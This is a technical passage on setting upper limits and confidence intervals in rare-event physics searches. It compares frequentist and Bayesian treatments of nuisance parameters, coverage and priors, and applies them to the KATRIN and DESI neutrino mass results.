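So far the experimenter has known the background exactly and recorded every signal event. In practice, both the background and the share of signal events that the detector records have to be estimated. If ε is the efficiency, the mean count is

εs + b.

Statisticians call ε and b nuisance parameters, because they affect the count but are not what the experiment is designed to measure. Heinrich and colleagues also include the beam intensity and running time in ε, so it can be larger than 1.

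Experimenters often estimate b from a control region, a part of the data that should contain no signal. If the expected background there is τ times that in the signal region, the control region's count y has a mean of τb, and y/τ is an estimate of b.

Using this estimate in a method designed for a known background can produce intervals that contain the true value too rarely. Suppose b = 1, there is no signal, and the control region is the same size as the signal region. The control region is empty 37% of the time. The background estimate is then zero, and the Feldman–Cousins interval excludes zero signal if the signal region contains even one event. Overall, the method's 90% intervals contain the true signal, zero, only 74% of the time. Rolke and López (2000), in *Confidence Intervals and Upper Bounds for Small Signals*, found undercoverage of this kind for a range of signals, although they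 note that the method was not designed for an uncertain background.

### Testing every combination

Neyman's construction can handle nuisance parameters directly. The analyst finds an acceptance region for every combination of s, ε and b, where an outcome now includes the control and calibration data as well as n. The interval includes a value of s if the observed data fall in the acceptance region for at least one combination with that value. As with a single unknown, coverage is at least 90% whatever the true values are.

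The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Testing 100 values for each of three unknowns means testing a million combinations, and each further unknown multiplies that number by 100. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (2023) notes that the calculation soon becomes intractable and points to a method from the neutrino experiment NOvA that keeps the coverage approximately right.

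The intervals can also be too long, because a false value of s stays in the interval if any background value makes it fit the data. For example, if two unknowns have Gaussian errors, projecting the usual 90% ellipse onto one axis gives an interval with 96.8% coverage for that unknown. With ten unknowns, the coverage is above 99.99%.

A better ordering rule reduces this overcoverage. Punzi's *Ordering Algorithms and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* proposes one that also behaves sensibly when the nuisance uncertainties are small. *Statistical Challenges for Searches for New Physics at the LHC* describes another, based on the profile likelihood. Both approaches also had to exclude irrelevant values of the nuisance parameters, which would otherwise spoil the projection.

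### Refitting the nuisance parameters

The profile likelihood avoids the large grid. For each s, the analyst finds the ε and b that fit the data best, and compares this fit with the best fit overall:

λ(s) = max L(s, ε, b) over ε and b / max L(s, ε, b) over s, ε and b.

In large samples, −2 ln λ at the true s follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. An approximate 90% interval therefore contains every s for which −2 ln λ(s) is at most 2.71.

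Suppose the efficiency is known to be 1, the signal region has eight events, and a control region five times as large has 15. The best fit is a background of b = 3 and a signal of s = 5. To test s = 1, the analyst refits b and gets 3.5, which partly makes up for the smaller signal. The 90% interval for s is 0.92 to 10.7. If b were known to be 3, the interval would be 1.20 to 10.6.

The large-sample approximation can be poor for low counts. For three events and no background, Cousins gets a 68% interval of 1.58 to 5.08 from the likelihood ratio, but the exact central interval is 1.37 to 5.92. The approximation also assumes that the best fit is not at a boundary.

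Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, found good coverage across more than 25,000 combinations of parameter values, but only after some repairs to their method. If the signal or control region contains no events, they extrapolate from the limits for one and two events. Without this step, some nominal 90% intervals had less than 68% coverage. If the upper limit is negative, they raise the count until the limit becomes positive. They admit that these repairs are "rather ad-hoc" and justify them by the resulting coverage.

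A compromise is to simulate experiments for each s, with the nuisance parameters fixed at the values refitted for that s, and use the simulations instead of the chi-square approximation. *Statistical Challenges for Searches for New Physics at the LHC* calls this the profile construction and notes that the neutrino experiment CHOOZ seems to have used both this and the full construction.

Surprisingly, an uncertain background can give a tighter limit than a known one. For one event in the signal region and none in an equally large control region, Rolke and López get a 90% upper limit of 3.65, compared with the Feldman–Cousins limit of 4.36 for b = 0. They point out that the event must be signal if the background is known to be zero, but could still be background if the control region is just empty.

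### Averaging over the nuisance parameters

A Bayesian gives the nuisance parameters priors and integrates them out:

p(s | n) ∝ π(s) ∫∫ P(n | s, ε, b) π(ε) π(b) dε db.

The priors for ε and b usually come from calibration data, so they are less controversial than the prior for s.

In 1992 Cousins and Highland proposed a hybrid method that averages the probability of the data over the efficiency ε and background b, and uses the averaged probability in a frequentist test. *RooStats for Searches* (2012) describes a particle physics software package with a version of this method that draws these nuisance parameters from their prior when it simulates experiments. The resulting limits needn't have the stated coverage for every value of ε and b.

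Heinrich and colleagues studied the fully Bayesian method. They estimate ε from a calibration count m with mean κε, where κ is known. A flat prior on ε then gives it a gamma distribution with mean (m + 1)/κ and a relative uncertainty of 1/√(m + 1). With κ = 100 and m = 99, the efficiency is 1.0 ± 0.1. These are their 90% upper limits for a known background of b = 3 and a flat prior on s:

| Events seen | ε exactly 1 | ε = 1.0 ± 0.1 |
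|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 4.36 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 7.60 | 7.80 |
| 10 | 12.41 | 12.81 |
| 20 | 24.05 | 25.05 |

A 10% uncertainty in the efficiency raises the limits by only 2% to 4%. The limit for a zero count still doesn't depend on the background, so uncertainty about the background doesn't affect it.

The coverage curves for b = 3 and a true efficiency of 1 stay above 90% over the plotted range, whether the uncertainty in ε is 10% or 20%. Coverage is close to 100% for signals of about one event or less. The curves are smoother than those for a known efficiency because the limit varies with the calibration count as well as with n. With a prior of 1/√s and a 10% uncertainty, the minimum coverage falls to about 87%.

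An uncertain efficiency also ends the exact agreement between CLs and the flat prior. For a zero count, the hybrid version of CLs sets (1 + s/κ)^(−(m+1)) equal to 0.1, whereas the Bayesian calculation sets (1 + s/κ)^(−m) equal to 0.1. If the mean efficiency is 1, the 90% limits are:

| Uncertainty in ε | Flat prior | Hybrid CLs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 2.52 | 2.41 |
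| 50% | 4.62 | 3.11 |
| 100% | none | 9.00 |

### Why the flat prior can fail

The flat prior gives no limit in the last row because the posterior has an infinite area. To see why, fix ε and integrate the likelihood over s, using t = εs:

∫₀^∞ e^(−εs) (εs + b)ⁿ ds = (1/ε) ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) (t + b)ⁿ dt.

The integral on the right doesn't contain ε, so the total area is proportional to ∫ π(ε)/ε dε. This is infinite if π(ε) is above zero at ε = 0. A detector with almost no efficiency would miss even an enormous signal, and the flat prior gives enormous signals infinite weight.

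A Gaussian density for ε, cut off at zero, always has this problem. With an uncertainty of 10%, its height at zero is only about 8 × 10⁻²², so a computer will return a sensible-looking limit. *Reference priors for high energy physics* warns that numerical cutoffs often hide the problem. With an uncertainty of 50%, the problem is obvious because the limit depends heavily on where the calculation stops. For a zero count, the 90% limit is about 25 if it stops at s = 100, about 180 at 1,000, and about 89,000 at a million.

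Heinrich and colleagues find an infinite limit reasonable when the calibration recorded no events, since there is then no evidence that the detector works. That argument doesn't apply to a well-calibrated detector whose efficiency is given a Gaussian density. In that case, the posterior's infinite area comes from the Gaussian's far tail near zero efficiency, and the Gaussian was chosen for convenience. The problem disappears with several channels whose efficiencies are independent, because all the efficiencies would have to be near zero at once.

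### Reference priors for signal and background

Demortier, Jain and Prosper give two ways to find a reference prior for s when calibration data provide priors for ε and b. In the first, the analyst holds ε and b fixed and applies Jeffreys's rule to s, which gives

π(s | ε, b) ∝ ε/√(εs + b).

The analyst then multiplies this by the priors for ε and b. The factor ε cancels the 1/ε that caused trouble for the flat prior, so the posterior has a finite area. This factor is easy to get wrong because an improper prior is defined only up to a constant, which here can depend on ε. Reference priors for several unknowns use a sequence of cutoffs to fix the constant. One plausible choice gave √ε instead of ε, and the posterior's area could then still be infinite.

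In the second method, the analyst first averages the model over ε and b, then applies Jeffreys's rule to s, the only unknown left. The two methods give almost identical posteriors in an example where ε and b each have a 20% uncertainty.

Casadei used the second method for a signal with an uncertain background and a known efficiency. When the observed count is zero and the background has a 10% uncertainty, his 95% limit rises from 2.55 for an expected background of 0.5 to 2.96 for an expected background of 8. Without background, the limit would be 1.92. Casadei concedes that this dependence on the background may look suboptimal to a Bayesian.

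A larger background uncertainty can also tighten the limit. For an expected background of 8, raising the uncertainty from 10% to 150% lowers the limit from 2.96 to 2.62, because such a broad gamma density has much of its weight near b = 0. Heinrich and colleagues warn against such behaviour because an experimenter could improve the limit by pretending to know less.

Casadei (2014), in *Reference analysis of the signal + background model in counting experiments II*, recommends a simpler default prior, √(b₀/(s + b₀)), where b₀ is the expected background. This is Jeffreys's prior for a known background, and by Casadei's measure it is within about 1% of the full reference prior when the expected background is more than four times its variance. He argues that there is therefore no reason to keep using the flat prior.

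### The marginalisation paradox

An analyst using a reference prior must specify which parameter is of interest, because a prior that looks neutral for all the unknowns together can be a poor choice for one of them. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed this in 1973 with what they called marginalisation paradoxes.

*Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) sets out an earlier example by Stone and Dawid. Suppose two radioactive sources have decay rates θφ and φ, and we want to know their ratio θ. The first source decays after a time x and the second after a time y. The probability density of z = y/x is θ/(θ + z)², which doesn't depend on φ. An analyst who sees only z therefore gets the posterior

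p(θ | z) ∝ π(θ) θ/(θ + z)².

Another analyst sees both times and puts a flat prior on φ. The likelihood is θφ² e^(−φ(θx + y)), and integrating over φ gives

p(θ | x, y) ∝ π(θ) θ/(θ + z)³.

This expression also depends on the data only through z, but it has a cube where the first has a square. The extra factor depends on z, so the first analyst cannot remove the difference by any choice of π(θ). With z = 1 and π(θ) = 1/θ for both analysts, the 90% upper limit on the ratio is 9.0 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

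A prior of 1/φ would make the analysts agree, but the prior that works depends on which parameter we want to estimate. For Gaussian measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reference prior for estimating μ is 1/σ. Demortier, Jain and Prosper show that the same prior leads to a paradox if we want to estimate the ratio θ = μ/σ. The reference prior for θ, 1/(σ√(1 + θ²/2)), avoids the paradox.

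Proper priors cannot produce the paradox. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) treats it as a warning not to assume that improper priors obey all the rules of ordinary probability. *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, as its title indicates, rejects the stronger conclusion that such priors are inconsistent. Either way, a flat prior on a nuisance parameter can change the answer by a factor of four, as it does in this example.

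### Flat priors in many dimensions

The effect grows with the number of unknowns. Suppose a search without background has several channels, each with its own unknown signal, and none of them records an event. If each signal has a flat prior, the 90% upper limit on the total signal depends on the number of channels:

| Channels | Limit on the total signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 3.89 |
| 5 | 7.99 |
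| 10 | 14.21 |

The total count is zero in every row, but the limit rises with the number of channels because a large total signal can be divided among them in more ways than a small one. With ten channels, the flat priors amount to a prior on the total signal S proportional to S⁹, which strongly favours large signals.

Applying Jeffreys's rule to all ten signals together lowers the limit only to 7.99. A reference prior that treats the total as the parameter of interest is proportional to 1/√S and gives a limit of 1.35 for any number of channels. But an analyst interested in one channel would need a different prior. Demortier, Jain and Prosper acknowledge that results may depend on how the analyst ranks the parameters, and suggest using the variation to judge how robust a result is.

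### Errors missing from the model

All these methods account only for uncertainties that the experimenter has included. Pagano (2026) studied omitted errors in *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* by generating data from an altered model and calculating intervals with the original one. He calls a coverage failure silent if a goodness-of-fit test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the original model barely more than 5% of the time.

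In a study comparing six methods, Pagano added six background events to a counting experiment with an expected background of three, but did not include them in the background estimate. When there was no signal, coverage fell from at least 90% to 12% for Feldman–Cousins intervals and to 21% for profile likelihood intervals. CLs and flat-prior upper limits always include zero, so they could not lose coverage in this case, and the extra events only raised the limits.

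Upper limits cover the true signal too rarely when the analysis overestimates the efficiency. For a true signal of six expected events, coverage fell from 94.5% to 41% for all four methods when the efficiency was 80% lower than assumed.

Searches that measure energies have more information, but it doesn't always reveal the error. Pagano simulated a dark-matter search and a search for a rare nuclear decay that would produce a peak at a known energy. The table gives results for the profile likelihood:

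| Error missing from the model | Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Test of fit raises alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter: 10 extra low-energy background events | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Dark matter: efficiency half the assumed value | 95% | 45% | 5% |
| Dark matter: particles have different speeds | 90% | 61% | 7% |
| Rare decay: six-event background peak at the signal energy | 90% | 2% | 6% |
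| Rare decay: the same peak 30 keV away | 90% | 96% | 80% |

With the wrong particle speeds, two newer methods that calibrate their regions with simulations had slightly lower coverage, at 56% and 53%. One of them includes a coverage check, but in the test with extra low-energy background the check still showed about 90% coverage because its simulations contained the same mistake.

Pagano proposes calculating, before running simulations, how far each suspected error would shift the fitted signal, in standard errors, and how much misfit would remain. A large shift with little misfit is dangerous. The shift predicts which end of the interval will fail, but it doesn't reliably predict how badly. In one case the formula predicted coverage of about 0.5%, but the simulations gave 20%.

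For dangerous errors, the study recommends adding a nuisance parameter with its own calibration data. In a counting example, this restored coverage to between 90% and 94% at the values tested, but increased the intervals' average length by a factor of up to 1.6. Without calibration data or an assumed bound on the error, one cannot distinguish the error from the signal, and no finite interval is possible. The study used deliberately severe errors, so its percentages don't show how often published limits are wrong.

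## Do objective Bayesian limits have good coverage?

Even with a correct model, a 90% credible interval need not contain the true value in 90% of experiments. Its coverage depends on the true value, the prior, and which 90% of the posterior the analyst reports.

The easiest case is the flat-prior upper limit in the bounded Gaussian model. It is the same as the CLs limit, so its coverage is at least 90% for every μ and 100% at μ = 0. Written out, the 90% limit is

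u(x) = x + Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.1Φ(x)).

Lower limits from the same prior behave very differently. A 90% lower limit has 10% of the posterior below it, so it is always above zero and misses μ = 0 in every experiment. A central credible interval leaves out 5% at each end, so its coverage is also zero at μ = 0, and it is still below 50% at μ = 0.06. This is a simple example of what Heinrich and colleagues warn about, that 95% credible intervals can have zero coverage for some true values.

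### The shortest credible interval

*Setting Confidence Belts* recommends the shortest 90% credible interval, which collects the values of μ with the highest posterior density. With a flat prior, it runs from zero to the upper limit u(x) if x is at most 1.34. For higher results it is x ± d, where Φ(d) = 0.5 + 0.45Φ(x). Like a Feldman–Cousins interval, it changes from an upper limit to a two-sided interval by itself, but its coverage is not always 90%:

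| True μ | Interval ends below μ | Interval starts above μ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| 2.67 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 89.6% |

The dip has the same cause as the 85% coverage of Physicist X, who switched between upper limits and central intervals. At μ = 2.67, the intervals that end below μ come from results below 1.34. They are upper limits, which leave out the top 10% of the posterior. The intervals that start above μ are two-sided and leave out only 5% at the bottom. The two miss rates add up to nearly 15%.

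Roe and Woodroofe proved that coverage cannot fall very far. Write α for the stated miss rate, here 0.1, and let x₁ and x₂ be the lowest and highest results whose intervals contain μ. For μ up to 2.67, the coverage is

½ + ½(1 − α)Φ(x₂) − αΦ(x₁).

For a Gaussian measurement x with unit variance and mean μ ≥ 0, a flat prior gives a shortest 1 − α credible interval that contains μ when x is between two values, x₁ and x₂. Coverage is therefore Φ(x₂ − μ) − Φ(x₁ − μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The first term is at least 1/(1 + α) and the second is at most α/(1 + α), so coverage is at least (1 − α)/(1 + α), or 81.8% for 90% intervals. This bound is loose because the first term is above 1/(1 + α) where coverage is lowest. Roe and Woodroofe found a minimum of about 86% numerically. *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (Marchand,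 Strawderman and colleagues, 2008) later showed that the minimum is between 1 − 3α/2 and 1 − 3α/2 + α²/(1 + α), which is between 85% and 85.9% for 90% intervals.

Counting experiments give similar figures. For b = 3, Roe and Woodroofe found coverage between about 86% and 96.6%. Across a range of signals and backgrounds, *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* also finds a minimum coverage of about 86%, which occurs for signals on the borderline of detection.

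Roe and Woodroofe suggest an adjustment for readers who want the full 90% coverage. Whenever the upper end of the interval is below x + 1.64, they raise it to that value. This affects only positive results, and the largest increase is 0.31 standard deviations, at x = 1.34. Coverage is then at least 90.0% everywhere, to three significant figures. For counts with b = 3, they use a slightly different adjustment, which raises the upper limit for a zero count from 2.30 to 2.53.

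### A parameter with two boundaries

Some parameters also have an upper boundary, such as KARMEN's mixing parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. In *On the discrepancy between Bayes credibility and frequentist probability of coverage*, Bahamyirou and Marchand consider a Gaussian mean that must lie between −m and m, in units of the standard deviation. They allow any continuous prior that is symmetric about zero, and intervals that move up as x rises and are mirror images for x and −x. For any credibility, the lowest coverage is then at most Φ(m), which is 84% for m = 1 and 69% for m = 0.5.

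If the interval for some positive x included −m, then by symmetry the interval for −x would include m. It would also include −m, because its lower end cannot be higher than that of the interval for x. It would then contain every allowed value and have a credibility of 100% instead of, say, 95%. So the interval for every positive x must exclude −m. If the true value is −m, x is positive with probability 1 − Φ(m), and whenever it is, the interval excludes the true value.

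With m = 1 and a flat prior, the shortest 95% interval has at least 95% coverage for true values between about −0.69 and 0.69, but only about 82% for true values near the physical boundaries.

Confidence intervals have the opposite problem here. Bahamyirou and Marchand prove that, for small m, a symmetric interval with the right coverage must sometimes contain the whole allowed range. The 95% Feldman–Cousins interval does so for m = 1 whenever x is between −0.64 and 0.64, which happens in 48% of experiments if μ = 0. Seidenfeld objected to trivial intervals like these. If the allowed range is narrow compared with the resolution, the experimenter has to accept either trivial intervals or low coverage near the ends.

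### Probability-matching priors

In 1963 Welch and H. W. Peers asked which priors give one-sided limits with approximately the right coverage. Statisticians now call these probability-matching priors, and Ghosh (2011) reviews them in *Objective Priors*. For k independent measurements that depend smoothly on one parameter, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k with most smooth priors and 1/k with Jeffreys's prior. No other prior achieves the 1/k rate in general.

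We can see roughly why from the unbounded Gaussian model. A flat prior gives exactly the right coverage there because changing μ only shifts the distribution of x. Jeffreys's prior is flat when the parameter is rescaled so that the experiment is equally precise at every value. On that scale, a measurement from a large data set is almost Gaussian with a fixed spread, so a flat prior gives almost the right coverage. In Ghosh's expansion of the posterior, the first correction to the Gaussian shape has one term from the asymmetry of the likelihood and another from the slope of the prior. Jeffreys's prior has the slope that removes the resulting error in coverage.

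The theorem applies to a fixed true value μ as the data accumulate. Any μ above zero eventually lies many standard errors from the boundary, but μ = 0 never does. At μ = 0, the flat-prior upper limit has 100% coverage and the lower limit has 0%, however many measurements we average. More data only narrow the range of μ in which the boundary matters, and μ is usually still in that range when an experimenter needs an upper limit.

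Small counts cause a separate difficulty. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that the theorem needs careful interpretation when the data are discrete. Without background, the coverage of the 90% upper limit from Jeffreys's prior drops each time the true signal passes the limit for another count:

| Count n | Limit for n events | Coverage just below this signal | Coverage just above it |
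|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 100% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 3.13 | 95.6% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 14.8 | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 113.5 | 90.8% | 89.1% |

Coverage settles around 90% quite soon as the signal grows, but the drops in coverage shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the signal. The theorem is therefore of little use for a search that finds one event or none.

With nuisance parameters, matching no longer picks out a single prior. *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) notes that in many cases a matching prior still matches after being multiplied by an arbitrary function of the nuisance parameter. Statisticians then often choose among these priors by requiring the error to shrink even faster, as k^(−3/2). Because matching is only a large-sample property, *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008), which checks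 nine objective priors, also calculates coverage for finite samples.

### No prior suits every kind of limit

Narsky compared four priors in *Expected Coverage of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for the Mean*, for signals s of up to ten events and expected backgrounds b of 0, 1, 3 and 6. None reached the stated coverage for upper limits, lower limits and central intervals alike. The flat prior's upper limits included the true signal often enough, but its lower limits did not. The opposite was true for 1/(s + b). Narsky considered 1/√(s + b) the most versatile prior, because its coverage was reasonable on average for all three types of interval.

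Three observed events with no background show what is going on. These are the 90% lower and upper limits, each computed separately:

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence limits | 1.10 | 6.68 |
| Flat prior | 1.74 | 6.68 |
| Jeffreys's prior, 1/√s | 1.42 | 6.01 |
| 1/s | 1.10 | 5.32 |

If we observe three events, we calculate the upper confidence limit from the probability of three or fewer events and the lower limit from the probability of three or more. Both calculations include the full probability of observing exactly three. A flat prior reproduces the upper limit and a 1/s prior reproduces the lower limit, but no single prior reproduces both. Jeffreys's prior in effect includes half the probability of the observed count on each side, which is why its coverage oscillates around 90% instead of staying above it.

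Narsky also mentions an argument for preferring methods that have the right coverage on average, rather than methods that always overcover. Whether this preference is reasonable depends on what one averages over.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

If the prior is proper, the coverage of a 90% credible interval averages exactly 90% over that prior. This follows from taking the subset C to be all possible results in the equation that protected Peter against Paula's bets.

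Average coverage can hide large differences between parameter values. For example, in the Gaussian model, the prior e^(−μ) has a mean equal to the measurement's standard deviation. Its 90% upper limit has coverage of 100% at μ = 0, 92% at μ = 1, 68% at μ = 2 and 62% at μ = 3. The average over the prior is still 90%, because values above 2 have a prior probability of only 14%. This average is relevant if parameters are drawn from the prior, but a neutrino's mass is a single fixed value, and coverage at that value may be well below 90%.

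For a flat prior, we have to define the average coverage as a limit over increasingly wide ranges of true values. The coverage of the flat-prior upper limit averages 91.8% over true values from 0 to 10 and 90.02% over values from 0 to 1,000. Coverage is still too high near the boundary, but large signals dominate the average, which is why Heinrich and colleagues considered the average academic for a flat prior. They point out that coverage can be at least 90% everywhere and still average 90%.

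They also describe a more practical average, taken over different experiments that measure the same s. In counting experiments, the signals at which coverage dips depend on the background and efficiency. These differ between experiments, so the experiments would not all be at a dip, and their average coverage could reach 90% even if no single experiment's coverage did so for every s. They add that most frequentists in particle physics do not accept this as sufficient. I think the argument reasonably justifies dips caused by whole-number counts, but not the undercoverage of the shortest Gaussian interval. That interval's coverage is below 90% for every μ above 1.64 standard deviations, so experiments precise enough to see the signal would all cover too rarely.

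### Tuning a Bayesian limit

In his comment on Mandelkern's article, Casella proposed tuning a Bayesian limit until its coverage is right. One can adjust either the prior or the credibility. For a background of three events, Heinrich and colleagues mention a prior of s^(−0.25), halfway between the flat prior and 1/√s, as a way to reduce the flat prior's excess coverage. Without background, the same prior gives a limit of 1.85 for a zero count, and coverage for signals just above 1.85 is only 84%, so the tuning has to be redone for each experiment.

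Adjusting the credibility is simpler for the shortest Gaussian interval. Raising it from 90% to 93% increases the minimum coverage to 90%.

Upper limits leave less room for tuning. An upper limit that rises with x and has exactly 90% coverage for every μ, including zero, must miss μ in the lowest 10% of results, which are those below μ − 1.28. The only such limit is the standard one, x + 1.28, which gives empty intervals when x is below −1.28. Any upper limit that never gives an empty interval has 100% coverage at μ = 0, so avoiding empty intervals requires some excess coverage near the boundary.

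### Is checking coverage a concession?

A Bayesian who states a personal prior doesn't need to check coverage. If e^(−μ) really describes a physicist's opinion, the 62% coverage at μ = 3 should hardly bother her, since she gives values above 3 a probability of 5%. An objective Bayesian can't make this argument, because a flat prior describes nobody's opinion. The prior needs some other justification, and coverage is a natural candidate. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, which recommends a flat prior for counting experiments, says that coverage is "in no way required" of a Bayesian interval but is a convenient property to have.

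A Bayesian concedes little to frequentism by using coverage to choose among priors that are already acceptable, but much more by letting coverage overrule the prior. For example, an analyst who used a flat prior for upper limits and a 1/(s + b) prior for lower limits, because each has the right coverage, would be describing the same knowledge of s in two incompatible ways. They would be using Bayes' theorem only as a convenient way to calculate confidence limits.

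Roe and Woodroofe's repair combines Bayesian and frequentist reasoning, which they concede may seem inelegant. The interval's credibility under the flat prior remains at least 90%, because the repair only lengthens the interval, and it is at most 94.5%. A Bayesian can therefore accept the interval as slightly conservative, and it also has the coverage a frequentist requires.

Frequentists can run the opposite check by calculating the credibility of their intervals. Heinrich and colleagues list credibility among the properties worth examining in any interval, and note that an interval can have both constant coverage and constant credibility only in a few special cases. For a zero count with b = 3, the 90% Feldman–Cousins limit of 1.08 has a credibility of 66% under a flat prior. But this figure depends on the prior. A physicist who expected about one signal event, and so used the prior e^(−s),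 would calculate a credibility of 88% for the same limit.

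## How much does the choice of method change published results?

The methods differ most when an estimate falls below the boundary, as happened in two recent neutrino measurements, one in a laboratory and one in cosmology.

### KATRIN's negative squared mass

The KATRIN experiment measures the energies of electrons from decaying tritium. A heavier neutrino takes more energy from the decay, which leaves fewer electrons near the maximum energy. Physicists fit the squared neutrino mass to the shape of the spectrum, and a slight excess of electrons near the maximum makes the fitted value negative.

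Aker and colleagues estimated a squared neutrino mass of −0.14 eV², with a standard error of about 0.13 eV², from 36 million electrons recorded over 259 days. If the neutrino had no mass, 14% of such experiments would give an estimate this low or lower. The model also fits the spectrum well (p = 0.84), so an ordinary fluctuation is enough to explain the negative estimate.

KATRIN's published 90% upper limit on the neutrino mass is 0.45 eV, calculated with the Lokhov–Tkachov method. The paper also reports a Feldman–Cousins limit of 0.31 eV, which is lower by a factor of 1.45. KATRIN measures the squared mass, for which the limits are 0.20 and 0.10 eV², a factor of two apart.

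A Gaussian model with the published estimate and a standard error of 0.13 eV² reproduces both limits to within about 3%, so we can use it to see what other methods would have given:

| Method | Calculated 90% limit | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard upper limit | 0.16 eV | |
| Flat prior on the mass | 0.31 eV | |
| Feldman–Cousins | 0.32 eV | 0.31 eV |
| CLs, or flat prior on the squared mass | 0.38 eV | |
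| Lokhov–Tkachov | 0.46 eV | 0.45 eV |

KATRIN has also done a Bayesian analysis of these data. Xu's 2025 doctoral thesis, *An Optimized Bayesian Analysis Framework for the KATRIN Experiment*, used a flat prior on the squared mass. Schwemmer (2026) said in *Direct Neutrino Mass Measurement and beyond with the KATRIN Experiment* that the collaboration had tried several priors, found consistent results and was preparing a publication. The table suggests that switching between a flat prior on the mass and one on its square would change the limit by about a fifth.

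### Why KATRIN chose the weaker limit

Aker and colleagues chose the Lokhov–Tkachov method because its limit stays at the experiment's sensitivity for any negative estimate instead of shrinking.

Choosing a method after seeing a negative estimate would be flip-flopping, but KATRIN was already using its method in its second measurement campaign, when the estimated squared mass was positive, at 0.26 ± 0.34 eV², and both frequentist methods gave the same limit. Aker, Beglarian and colleagues (2021), in *First direct neutrino-mass measurement with sub-eV sensitivity*, reported an upper limit on the mass of 0.9 eV from both frequentist methods and 0.85 eV from a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior on the squared mass. For the first two campaigns combined, Lehnert (2021), in *New KATRIN results*, gave 0.8 eV for both frequentist methods and 0.73 eV for the Bayesian one.

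The Bayesian limits were the tightest in 2021 because they are one-sided, whereas the frequentist methods also allow for a two-sided interval. Bayesian limits are more conservative only when the estimate is negative, because the Feldman–Cousins limit then falls faster and becomes the tighter of the two.

The choice of headline limit also affects how much progress an experiment appears to make. Between the combined 2021 result and the 259-day result, the standard error fell from 0.3 to about 0.13 eV², which corresponds to an improvement in the mass by a factor of about 1.5. The Lokhov–Tkachov limit improved by a factor of 1.8 and the Feldman–Cousins limit by a factor of 2.6. Both improved by more than 1.5 because the estimate of the squared mass also moved from above zero to below it.

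There was also a practical reason to be wary of a limit that depends on exactly how negative the estimate is. Parno (2026), in *Overview of Neutrino-Mass Determination*, describes two problems that the team found only after first looking at the result. One campaign contained runs that were too different to combine into a single spectrum, and two methods of measuring the electrons' energy loss in the source disagreed. The corrections changed the estimate little compared with its uncertainty. But in the Gaussian model, an upward shift of only 0.05 eV² would raise the Feldman–Cousins limit from 0.32 to 0.37 eV and leave the Lokhov–Tkachov limit unchanged.

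The drawback is that KATRIN does not exclude masses between 0.31 and 0.45 eV, although another method with the same coverage would. This matters little for the smallest masses that oscillation experiments allow, because every limit in the table is far above them. According to Xu, these masses are 0.009 eV if two of the three neutrinos are light and one is heavier (normal ordering), and 0.050 eV if two are heavier and one is light (inverted ordering).

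### KATRIN's full data

KATRIN finished taking data in October 2025, after 1,000 measurement days. In June 2026, Schwemmer reported that the team was still analysing the full set of 230 million electrons. No mass limit from these data had appeared by early December 2026.

Mertens (2025), in *Light, lighter, neutrinos*, expects the full data to improve the sensitivity by a factor of 1.5, to about 0.3 eV. If the new estimate is exactly zero, both frequentist methods will give this value as the limit. That would be a clear improvement on 0.45 eV but almost no improvement on the Feldman–Cousins limit of 0.31 eV, despite nearly four times as many days of data. If the new estimate is positive, the Feldman–Cousins limit could get worse, as happened to KARMEN.

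### DESI and the sum of the neutrino masses

Cosmological limits on the sum of the three neutrino masses are now so tight that the choice of method determines whether they conflict with laboratory results. Neutrinos acted like radiation in the early universe and like dark matter later, so their masses affect how the universe expanded. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) traces this expansion using a characteristic distance between galaxies, a remnant of sound waves in the early universe.

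Oscillation experiments measure differences between the squared neutrino masses, which set a minimum for the sum of the masses. *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (JUNO Collaboration, 2026) provides the latest values. If the lightest neutrino has no mass, they give a sum of 0.059 eV for normal ordering and 0.100 eV for inverted ordering. Combined with accelerator data, JUNO's results favour normal ordering by at least 2.1 standard deviations.

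*Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (Elbers, Aviles and colleagues, 2025) combines DESI's distance measurements with cosmic microwave background data. Under the standard cosmological model, with a prior that starts at zero, the 95% Bayesian limit on the sum of the neutrino masses is 0.064 eV. The 95% Feldman–Cousins limit is 0.053 eV, which is below the minimum implied by oscillation experiments.

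A Gaussian likelihood centred on −0.035 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV, reproduces both limits. It is only an approximation, but it lets us calculate what other choices would give:

| Method | Lowest sum allowed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard upper limit | 0 | 0.036 eV |
| Feldman–Cousins (published) | 0 | 0.053 eV |
| Flat prior (published) | 0 | 0.064 eV |
| Lokhov–Tkachov | 0 | 0.084 eV |
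| Feldman–Cousins | 0.059 eV | 0.083 eV |
| Flat prior | 0.059 eV | 0.102 eV |
| Flat prior | 0.100 eV | 0.134 eV |

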